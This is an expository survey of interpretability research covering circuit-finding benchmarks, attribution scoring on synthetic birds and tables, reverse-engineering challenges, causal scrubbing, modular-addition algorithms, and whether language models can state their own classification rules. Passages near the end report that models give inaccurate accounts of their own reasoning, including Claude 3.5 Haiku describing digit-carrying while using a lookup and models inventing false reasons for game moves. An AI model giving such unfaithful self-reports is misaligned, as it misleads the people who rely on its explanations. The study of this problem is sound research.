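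Other interventions mostly confirmed the circuits. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a part's values with their average, only parts inside the circuit affected the answers. When they replaced the values with zeros, some parts outside the circuit did too. They suspect this result comes from using zeros, which many researchers consider an unreliable test, but they allow that the circuits may not be entirely accurate.

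Gupta and colleagues then tested five ways of finding circuits on the 16 networks. ACDC, which keeps only the connections whose removal changes the output, clearly beat a method that learns which parts to switch off ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier comparisons had not shown which was better. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, did poorly, but a version based on integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that this version and ACDC are equally good on these tasks, although finding no difference on 16 small networks is weak evidence of that.

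This ranking may not fully carry over to ordinarily trained networks. The benchmark networks' weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained transformer than the compiled weights are. On 11 tasks, removing the parts that ACDC rejected also had an effect on accuracy closer to that seen in ordinary networks. But Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded, and they suggest the small gradients as one reason some gradient-based methods did badly. If so, part of the ranking reflects how the benchmark was made. This also weakens their claim that a method that fails here will fail on large language models, since a large model may have usable gradients.

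Each InterpBench network performs only one task, which is too few for Gupta and colleagues to test sparse autoencoders. These try to split a network's activations into separate meaningful features. *MIB* (2025), a broader Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers them. Its results support the value of attribution methods but cast doubt on whether sparse autoencoders help locate variables that researchers already know the network uses.

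Two more recent papers build on the same networks. InterpBench could not be used to grade explanations written in words. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) therefore traces 163 components in 84 circuits back to the program variables they implement, and uses the result to grade explanations from AI agents. The tasks are varied and mostly unfamiliar, so an agent is less likely to score well by remembering published circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses InterpBench alongside four circuits that researchers found in ordinarily trained transformers, three of them in the language model GPT-2 small. These transformers are more realistic than InterpBench's networks, but their reference answers come from interpretability research and could be wrong.

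### Measuring importance by removing a bird's parts

Researchers can also measure what a trained network relies on, instead of designing a network with a known rule. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A program draws the birds, so it can redraw a bird without its beak and keep the position and background the same. The resulting drop in the network's score for the correct species measures the beak's importance.

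A bird without a beak would normally be a strange input, so Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five randomly chosen parts from each bird in half of the 50,000 training images. If the remaining parts fitted several species, the training treated all of those species as equally correct. The network has therefore already learned to classify birds without beaks when a beak is removed during testing. The researchers also checked that a network can't identify a bird with no parts left, which means that the background doesn't reveal the species.

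To score an explanation, Hesse and colleagues add up its importance within each part and compare the ranking of the parts with the measured ranking:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

$\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$, so 1 is perfect and an unrelated ranking would average 0.5. The columns are three kinds of image network, the last a transformer. RISE hides random parts of the image and gives more importance to regions that tend to be visible when the score is high.

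| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Gradient times input is barely better than chance, and the order of the other methods changes from one network to the next. LIME's published score is 0 only because the version tested marks regions as important or not, without ranking them. ProtoPNet, a network designed to explain its predictions by showing similar patches in training images, scored 0.24. That corresponds to an average correlation of −0.52, so it tended to rank the parts in reverse order.

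Another FunnyBirds score still depends on the labelling rule. It compares the explanation with every set of parts that is enough to identify the species and keeps the best match. If the beak and tail are enough, and so are the wings and eyes, an explanation that names the beak and tail gets the full score even for a network that uses only the wings and eyes.

### Silhouettes, time series and tables

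The September 2026 framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extends this approach to other kinds of data. Its reference is the change in the model's output $f$ when component $S_j$ of the input $x$ is removed or altered:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

For binary images, the researchers turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable species. For time series, they followed each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from a fixed centre, giving up to 1,251 values. They removed the part from the image first and then converted the result. The tables have three features between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, and the label depends on whether

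$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

exceeds 0.6. Here the intervention lowers one feature by a single step.

The classifiers predicted the class with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. A weak classifier doesn't invalidate the test, because the reference comes from the classifier itself. This is an advantage over tests on altered datasets, which need a classifier with near-perfect accuracy.

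The main score is the overlap between the explanation $e$ and the reference $g$, $\sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$, after each is scaled to add up to 1. A perfect match scores 1. Among the methods in the table, DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity on the input with its activity on a baseline. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP scores from a sample of altered inputs, and T-SHAP does something similar for windows of time. LORE learns simple rules from inputs near the one it explains.

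| Method | Binary images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

No method averages above 0.38 on the silhouettes, but individual scores vary widely. Integrated gradients averages 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.43, close to the maximum of about 0.49 possible with that average. The method must therefore match the reference closely on some silhouettes and hardly at all on others.

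The ranking also depends on the measure used to compare the explanation with the reference. LIME has the lowest overlap on silhouettes, but it does best on a measure of whether important pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones. It scores 0.93 on this measure, while the gradient scores 0.50, which is no better than chance. LIME first divides the image into patches that roughly separate the bird from the background, so it can find the bird without finding the part that matters.

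KernelSHAP scored only 0.007 on time series. An explanation that gave every moment the same score would get 0.33 if the relevant parts covered a third of the outline evenly. The researchers suggest that KernelSHAP scored low because it treated each moment as a separate feature and because they used a small set of background data to save computing time. T-SHAP used the same kind of background data but grouped the moments into windows, and it scored 0.42, so the first cause looks more important. The result is a good reason not to run KernelSHAP on a thousand separate moments, but it is weak evidence about SHAP in general.

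### Is the measured reference fair?

The gradient's score of 0.98 on tables is much less impressive than it looks, because the gradient and the reference are nearly the same calculation. The reference is the change in output for a step of 0.01, and dividing it by 0.01 gives almost exactly the gradient. The division makes no difference to the comparison because both lists are scaled to add up to 1.

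We can see how this affects other methods by using them to explain the output of a model that returns the weighted sum above, without the cut-off, for the input (0.8, 0.5, 0.2).

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step reference | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.996 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.659 |

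Integrated gradients correctly attributes 0.48 of the 0.69 output to raising feature 1 from 0 to 0.8. The reference ranks feature 1 below feature 2 because the sine curve is flattening at 0.8, so a further step changes the output little. The method loses a third of the marks because it explains the whole output rather than the effect of that further step.

The extreme case is the flat region of Sundararajan and colleagues' one-feature function, where the reference, like the gradient, would wrongly give the feature no importance. On the silhouettes, where the intervention removes a whole part, the gradient scores no higher than integrated gradients.

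The altered silhouettes are also less certain to be familiar to the model than altered versions of the original birds. The framework removes a part by setting its pixels to the background value. Removing an eye this way leaves a hole in the head, but the silhouette of a bird drawn without eyes would have no hole. Unless the training silhouettes contained such holes, the model may be reacting to the hole rather than to the missing eye.

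Even when every altered image is familiar, removing one part at a time misses redundant evidence, as in the OR example. FunnyBirds contains a lot of this redundancy. Its parts can be combined in 2,592 ways, and Hesse and colleagues picked 50 of these at random as the species. Removing one part from a typical bird makes it fit a second species only about 8% of the time, averaged over the five parts. In the other 92% of cases, the remaining four parts still identify the species, and the network learned from its training images to recognise the species from those four. The network's score may still fall, and the measurement records that fall, but a perfectly trained network would name the same species.

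Training on incomplete birds keeps the altered images similar to the training images, but it makes redundancy worse because the network learns to classify birds without any particular part. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their reference simplifies by assuming a model that processes each part individually. Some of their other scores are based on removing several parts at once, which catches some of the redundancy.

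A fuller measurement would take little compute. The five parts can be kept or removed in 32 combinations, and the network has trained on birds with any number of parts missing. Running all 32 versions of the 500 test images would take 16,000 predictions and would reveal every case in which one part substitutes for another. The results would still have to be combined into five importance scores, and SHAP's way of combining them is only one of several.

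### What each approach guarantees

A built-in rule is known for every input, even unusual ones, and can specify the steps inside the network as well as the features that matter. For example, a network built to count colours will count them in any image. This guarantee applies only to the network with the built-in rule, which may have spikes or tiny gradients that ordinary training wouldn't produce. InterpBench's guarantee is narrower than that of a network whose weights are set by hand, because its training checked the parts with no assigned role only on inputs from the task.

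Measuring a classifier's rule works on networks that learned from examples, whatever they learned, and it can expose reliance on an unrelated feature that the designer never meant them to use. It establishes only how the output changes under the interventions tried, on the images tested. Because it records only outputs, it can't be used to grade a circuit.

Even knowing the complete rule doesn't determine the correct attribution, as the OR example shows. A fair benchmark therefore has to define what its scores mean and test only methods meant to compute the same thing.

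A colour-counting network would not reliably show how an attribution method behaves on the hospital's X-ray classifier. Measuring the X-ray classifier's own rule is closer to what the hospital needs, but it would require software that can erase a lesion or a timestamp without leaving a trace, and preferably a classifier trained on such edited scans.

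## Reverse-engineering networks trained on a known rule

The makers of colour-counting networks and compiled transformers know how their networks work because they chose the steps themselves. Researchers who reverse-engineer a network start with a trained one and try to work out what it computes and how. They usually choose the network and the task, so they may choose ones that suit their methods. Stephen Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes a contest he set up in 2023 to remove that choice. He invented two labelling rules, trained a small network on each, and published the networks but not the rules. Entrants had to recover each rule as a program and explain how the network classified its inputs. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn won on both networks, but they recovered only one of the rules.

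### The digit network

One network sorted MNIST's handwritten digits into two classes of roughly equal size and labelled 95.58% of test images correctly. Casper supplied a picture of a handwritten 1 as a hint.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn studied the layer of 200 neurons just before the output. They compressed each image's 200 activations into the two numbers that captured most of the variation. The plotted points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the two arms. They then generated images that strongly activated each neuron. The neurons associated with one arm responded to something like a 1, and those associated with the other responded to its photographic negative. The hint picture was the most extreme image on one arm, and its negative fitted the other.

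They concluded that the network measures how closely an image resembles the hint picture. With pixel values between 0 and 1, let $x_i$ be a pixel of the image and $c_i$ the same pixel of the hint picture. Their similarity score is

$$S = \sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Images with a middling score get label 0, and those with a very high or very low score get label 1. This rule matched 96.2% of the network's labels, and Casper confirmed it. His own program used the total pixel-by-pixel difference from the hint picture, with label 1 for small and large differences and label 0 for those in between. That sounds like a different rule, but if every pixel of the hint picture is pure black or white,

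$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2S,$$

so a middling score is a middling difference. (Real MNIST digits have some grey pixels, so the two rules can disagree slightly.)

A match of 96.2% is about as good as the labelling rule itself could achieve, because the network mislabels roughly 4% of images. But the match doesn't explain how the network works. Casper regrets giving the hint, because it let one person find the rule by experimenting with the network without studying its internals.

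Heimersheim and Hobbhahn identified 48 neurons that detect the hint picture, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing. All the active ones push the output towards class 1, so class 0 is the default, much as "cycle" was for the graph network that recognised only houses. The researchers tested this mechanism by disabling groups of neurons. Setting the 31 neurons to zero moved almost every image into class 1, because these neurons hold the output down slightly even when they detect nothing. They therefore set each neuron to the lowest value it took on any image instead. Disabling the 31 neurons this way reduced performance to chance on images resembling the negative, while disabling the 48 made almost no difference there. The reverse was true on images resembling the hint picture.

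### Causal scrubbing

Their most demanding test was a version of the method introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Any explanation of how a network works implies that some of its internal values are interchangeable. For example, if a neuron only detects whether a picture resembles a 1, replacing its value on one such picture with its value on another should not hurt the network's performance. Causal scrubbing makes every swap the explanation allows at once, then measures how well the network performs.

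Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, illustrates this with a network that reads several numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. A further part, C, supposedly doesn't matter. To test this on the input (5, 6, 7):

1. Pick a random input for which D should give the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
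2. On that input, A's check should succeed and B's should fail. Pick a new input for A whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and one for B whose second number isn't, such as (7, 2, 5). Pick any input for C.
3. Run A on the 4 and B on the 2, filling in their other numbers from random inputs.
4. Feed the results from A, B and C into D, and compare the final output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).
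5. Repeat for many inputs, and compare the average error with the original network's.

By the end, the network is running on a mix of unrelated inputs that share only what is important under the hypothesis. If the network relies on anything else, its performance should drop. The replacement values come from real inputs because a neuron may never normally take the value zero, as was the case with the 31 neurons.

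Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced the values of the 121 inactive neurons with values from random images. For each detector that should have been active, they used its value on another image with a similar score. For each that should have been inactive, they used its value on another image where it should also be inactive. Between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and this result held as long as scores were allowed to differ by no more than about 1%. They had to accept similar scores because two images seldom have exactly the same one. Redwood Research lists its own requirement of exact equality as a limitation.

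This is strong evidence about what the 200 neurons detect, but it provides little evidence about how the earlier layers compute the similarity, because the hypothesis didn't cover those layers. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* uses sorting to illustrate the general point. If a hypothesis specifies only that some part of a network sorts a list, the test can't distinguish which sorting algorithm that part uses. To test the algorithm, a researcher has to break the hypothesis into the algorithm's steps.

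Causal scrubbing also can't separate features that always occur together. If every scan with a lesion, and no others, had a timestamp, the hypothesis that a neuron detects lesions would permit the same swaps as the hypothesis that it detects timestamps, so both would pass. Like accuracy figures, the test therefore can't reveal the shortcut unless someone adds scans that have only one of the two features.

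A false hypothesis can pass even when its predicted outputs differ from the network's. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a network that should compute the XOR of two bits but returns the first, so it is right half the time. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second. The test then keeps the second bit and randomises the first, which makes the network's output random. The output is still right half the time, so the average error doesn't change and the hypothesis passes. Comparing each output with the original network's would expose the mistake, since half of them change. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's test on the digits made this comparison.

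Most hypotheses pass only partly, and it isn't clear what a partial score means. When Redwood Research tested its hypothesis about a network that checks whether brackets balance, two versions preserved 88% and 84% of the network's performance, and a more specific version combining them preserved 72%. One of the method's inventors later admitted not knowing what such numbers mean. According to another comment from the team, it abandoned interpretability research partly because of poor scores.

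### A transformer that did without the formula

Casper's other network was a one-layer transformer that reads two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, from 0 to 112. He trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs. It labelled 97.27% of the other half correctly, and 98.6% of all pairs. The secret program keeps a running total $z$, which starts at 0:

- Add 3 if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$.
- Subtract 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$.
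- Round $x^{1.5}$ down, take the remainder after division by 8, and add that remainder minus 5.
- Add 5.5 if $y < 133 - x$ and $z$ is now below −3.

The label is 0 if the final value of $z$ is negative and 1 otherwise. For the pair (4, 9), $z$ takes the values 3, 1, −4 and 1.5, so the label is 1. For (5, 9), $z$ takes the values 3, 1 and −1, then remains at −1, so the label is 0. On a grid with one row for each $x$, the labels form irregular stripes cut by curves.

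Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no trace of the square roots or remainders. They froze the network's attention weights at their average values. The frozen network still gave the same label as the original on 92.9% of pairs, so they analysed this simpler version. It behaved as if it looked up two values for $x$ and two for $y$, then applied two filters:

$$\text{label } 1 \iff u_1(x) + v_1(y) > t_1 \ \text{ and } \ u_2(x) + v_2(y) > t_2.$$

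Here $u_1$, $u_2$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are lists with one learned value for each number. The formula matched 97.9% of the frozen network's labels and 91.5% of the original's. The researchers concluded that the network had mostly memorized the shapes on the grid, and that nobody could realistically recover the secret program from it.

This account also held up under resampling. After every permitted swap, the original network kept about 94% of its labels. The researchers estimated the loss at around 4 percentage points because they took 98.6% to be the highest possible score. But one partial version of the test scored 99.3%, which suggests that the maximum was 100% and the loss nearly 6 points.

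The network did more than memorize individual pairs, since it correctly labeled about 97% of the pairs it had never seen. Each value of $x$ appeared in training with about half of the possible values of $y$, so the network could learn the pattern of each row and fill in the gaps. This works well only inside the grid. The network has no entry for 200, so it can't label the pair (200, 9), which the secret program could label.

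Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't regard the missing program as a failure, because they had set out to understand the network and doubted that knowing the program would help anyone predict the network's behaviour. Casper agreed that their explanation was thorough and declared the challenge solved, "just with an asterisk". But he concluded that if networks tend to fill in between known examples rather than discover programs, even an excellent account of a network may reveal little about the process that produced its data. He expects this to limit attempts to explain larger networks in full.

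One small transformer is weak evidence for a claim about networks in general, especially since the digit network did learn something close to its labelling rule. On this transformer, though, the two views are compatible, because the solvers were asking about the model's rule and Casper was also asking about the labelling rule, which turned out to be different. An explanation that the network compares $x^2$ with $200\sqrt{y}$ would have matched the labelling rule perfectly but been false by the solvers' analysis.

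### A rival account of the same transformer

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* disputes the idea that the transformer lacks a coherent algorithm. The label changes at most twice along each row of the grid, which leaves only six patterns, such as all 0s or 0s followed by 1s. According to this analysis, the network builds these patterns from four moves: pushing the whole row towards 1, the right-hand part towards 1, the left-hand part towards 0, or the right-hand part towards 0.

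The author chose one neuron for each move, switched off the other 1,020 in that layer, and added up the four neurons' contributions. The result matched 98.7% of the network's labels. There are about 46 billion ways to choose four neurons from 1,024, so a good match could in principle be luck. That is less likely because the author also found that most of the influential neurons fall into families resembling these four.

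The two accounts also disagree about attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected its variation to be basically noise. The later analysis froze some of the eight attention heads and left others working:

| Heads left working | Labels matching the original network |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Head 2 | 97.1% |
| Head 4 | 95.4% |
| Heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |
| Any one of the other six | 92.9% to 93.3% |

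Two heads account for nearly all of the variation's effect, which would be surprising if the variation were noise that the network had merely learned to tolerate. The author suggests that these heads imperfectly pass on information about $y$. A simple probe could read $x$ from the network's internal state with 100% accuracy but $y$ with only 78%. Imperfect information about $y$ would help explain why the network made mistakes only near the curved boundaries, a question Casper had left open. The stripes depend mainly on $x$, while placing a boundary within a row requires an accurate value of $y$.

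The author isn't sure that this account is right either. They set a transformer's weights by hand to follow a similar procedure, and it reproduced the labelling rule. This shows that the procedure can work in a transformer, but Casper's network may do something else. They also point out that if their account is correct and the earlier one is wrong, causal scrubbing failed to catch the error. Each account may also be partly right. The author later suggested that the network might combine an algorithm with interpolation, following row rules but filling in the cut-off points from nearby examples. Casper called the case for the new analysis compelling and thought it went a little further than the earlier solution in one respect.

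### Two ways to add on a clock

Neither explanation of the transformer accounted for all of its outputs, so better evidence might have decided between them. Work on modular addition tests whether perfect outputs would be enough to show how a network works. The labelling rule adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$, as on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock.

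Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for $p = 113$. It first memorised them and much later became almost perfect on the rest. They found that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. With $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, its score for a candidate answer $c$ is approximately a weighted sum of the waves

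$$\cos\big(w_k(a + b - c)\big)$$

for five values of $k$. Every wave peaks at the correct answer. A single wave is almost as high at some wrong answers, but those differ from one wave to the next, so the sum makes the correct answer stand out.

The five waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of them from the scores made the network considerably worse, while removing everything except the five waves cut its error by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions that carry the waves in the layer before the output, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability. Unlike Casper's transformer, this network had a compact procedure that works for every pair, although a person would be unlikely to add this way.

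In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then found a different procedure in a very similar network. They used $p = 59$ and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, and both were right on every pair. The standard one followed the procedure just described, which they call the Clock. The other followed one they call the Pizza, which places both numbers on a circle and finds the point halfway between them.

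On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two positions, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°. The Clock has to multiply values from its two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute.

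The Pizza works poorly for numbers opposite each other on the circle, because their halfway point is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensates for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It was right on 32.8% of pairs with one circle and 91.4% with three.

This weakness is also how researchers can tell the procedures apart. The Pizza's score for an answer contains an extra factor:

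$$\left|\cos\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\right| \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The network should therefore be less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite, and the constant-attention network was. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock might have accepted that formula as a decent approximation.

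The final answers can't distinguish the two networks, because they are the same for all 3,481 pairs. A list of the important inputs wouldn't distinguish them either, because both procedures need both numbers. Other procedures are also possible. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and some apparently used a mixture. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles at all.

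Later work has questioned how different the procedures are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines neurons from both kinds of network and describes them as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. One group of Pizza neurons, for instance, responds to numbers about four apart. Each group narrows down the answer, and together they determine it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) is similarly cautious, writing of networks "claimed to learn" Clocks and Pizzas. Whether two networks use the same algorithm seems to depend on how much detail the description includes, since both can use the remainder idea while only one of them multiplies.

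### Many explanations of one network

The Clock and the Pizza belong to different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single network has a single correct explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough that they could check every candidate circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input when run alone. On average, each could be read as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates, all consistent with its neurons' values. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping values had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, and both algorithms fitted perfectly.

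Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number but still left more than one.

There are so many readings partly because the test is lenient. A circuit passes if it can compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, even if the whole network doesn't rely on it. The OR example showed the same gap between sufficiency and necessity. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and InterpBench's training similarly penalised any influence from parts with no assigned step. A stricter test would probably eliminate many of the 45,543 circuit readings, though nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

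Researchers also need to limit how complex a translation they use to match an algorithm to a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. Complex translations achieved over 80% accuracy on swap tests even for networks with random weights, so a high score can be as uninformative as a heatmap that stays the same after randomisation.

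These networks are tiny, but the question has since been studied in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) criticises benchmarks such as MIB for rewarding the smallest circuit that does a task, because this assumes that each behaviour has one essential core. Different circuits could still be harmless if they were interchangeable versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites some support for this from a study in which individual components of language models changed during training while the overall algorithm stayed stable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested circuits found with different but defensible method choices, and reports that they weren't functionally interchangeable.

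Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of selected groups of 12 neurons in small language models. One experiment used questions that combine two facts, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from a question about the film's main character usually made the model prefer "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two subsets with no shared neurons could each change the preference alone.

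That rules out the claim that the 12 neurons form one indispensable unit, but it doesn't show that there are two separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so if the model's output only slightly favored "Scar", either half of one large mechanism might be enough to change the answer. In line with this, separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence was lower, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

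Another of Yavuz's experiments supports Redwood Research's preference for real replacement values. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they couldn't have determined which city the model chose, although the zeroing result alone looks like good evidence that they did.

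Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make identical predictions. An explanation of a network might similarly be good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. How much uniqueness matters depends on what someone wants to know. If the X-ray classifier uses the lesion according to every account that survives testing, the hospital can rely on that finding without knowing which account is right. It would need to choose between the accounts if they predicted different classifier outputs for a new kind of scan.

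## Language models asked to state the rule they classify by

Researchers reached two competing explanations of even a one-layer transformer. Finding the rule seems easier with a language model that classifies text, because people can ask it which rule it uses.

A language model's stated rule may correctly describe the labels in its prompt but not how the model itself classifies. Suppose a prompt contains 30 short scan reports labelled "cancer" or "no cancer", and most of the reports that mention a lesion also mention a timestamp. The model could correctly state that the label depends on whether a report mentions a lesion, yet label the next report by its timestamp. A person who read the same 30 reports could state the rule too, and their answer would not be evidence of how the model classifies.

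*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model does this partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct rule for addition but leaves out the lookup.

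### Rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'"

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested whether models can state the rule they classify by. They used 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "starts with the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Each input was a string of five words or numbers. The model had to label a new string using labelled examples in its prompt. In separate prompts, also with labelled examples, it had to choose the rule from two options or write it in its own words.

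Sherburn and colleagues checked whether a model followed a rule by editing the strings in 15 ways, such as misspelling the key word or replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato". The examples in the prompt never included the kind of edit under test. They then scored each model on the three kinds of rule it applied best to ordinary strings.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings correctly | Labels edited strings correctly | Picks the rule from two options | Writes the rule |
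|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

The larger GPT-3 followed its rules almost as well as GPT-4 but could rarely state them. Sherburn and colleagues trained it further until it labelled over 90% of both ordinary and edited strings correctly for ten rules. It never stated the rule in 200 subsequent attempts. After training on correct statements of other rules, its accuracy at stating the rule was still 0% for seven of the ten.

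The check on this retrained model was weaker because its training had included the same kinds of edit as the test. When the researchers left one kind, Markdown formatting, out of the training, accuracy on those edits stayed above 90% for only three of the ten rules. The model's rule therefore differed somewhat from the labelling rule. But the grading accepted any statement that described the model's behaviour well, so this difference doesn't explain a score of zero.

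GPT-4's successes are harder to interpret than GPT-3's failures. The labelled strings were still in the prompt when GPT-4 stated its rule, and Sherburn and colleagues found that 16 examples were enough for a person to work out any of the rules. GPT-4 could therefore have inferred the rule from the examples without drawing on the process that produced its own labels. The researchers consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. They also note that a model might actually be following the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and the tests would miss the second condition because none of them includes that invented word.

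Newer models' ability to state a rule is still only loosely linked to their ability to use it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which uses text games with hidden rules, reports a rank correlation of 0.54 between how well models stated the rules and how efficiently they played, compared with 0.85 for people.

A model trained on a rule, rather than shown examples of it in the prompt, can't read the rule off those examples, but it can still guess. Ryd's *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes a task in which a model looks up two numbers in a table, combines them in an unstated way and uses the result to find a colour. When the hidden step was addition, the trained model often stated it correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before training. On a board game with an invented capture rule, models learned good moves but typically made up false reasons for them. Ryd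 cautions that the training was very narrow, which may have made the rules harder to put into words.

### Preferences that common sense can't supply

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made guessing much harder by using random rules. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had five weights $\omega_i$, drawn at random between −100 and 100. The correct choice was the option with the higher total

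$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value for attribute $i$, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights.

These target weights are the labelling rule. To estimate the model's rule, Plunkett and colleagues had the model make 50 new choices per character, then fitted a logistic regression to find the weights that best predict those choices. They call these the learned weights. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute and averaged ten answers to get the reported weights.

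| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and the trained model's report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights and the report after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Learned weights and the original model's report | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so knowing what people usually want doesn't help in guessing his weights. Common sense could still have helped if the models kept some of their ordinary preferences, which they may have done because they learned the targets imperfectly. The bottom row shows that this had little effect. The models also couldn't infer the weights by rereading their choices, which were in other conversations.

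Even with random weights, training could have taught the models two separate things. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth might also have taught it, through a different part of the network, to write a negative number beside "ceiling height" when asked about Macbeth. The report would be accurate, but the process behind the choices wouldn't have produced it. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and don't claim that the models introspected.

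### Which comparison tests faithfulness

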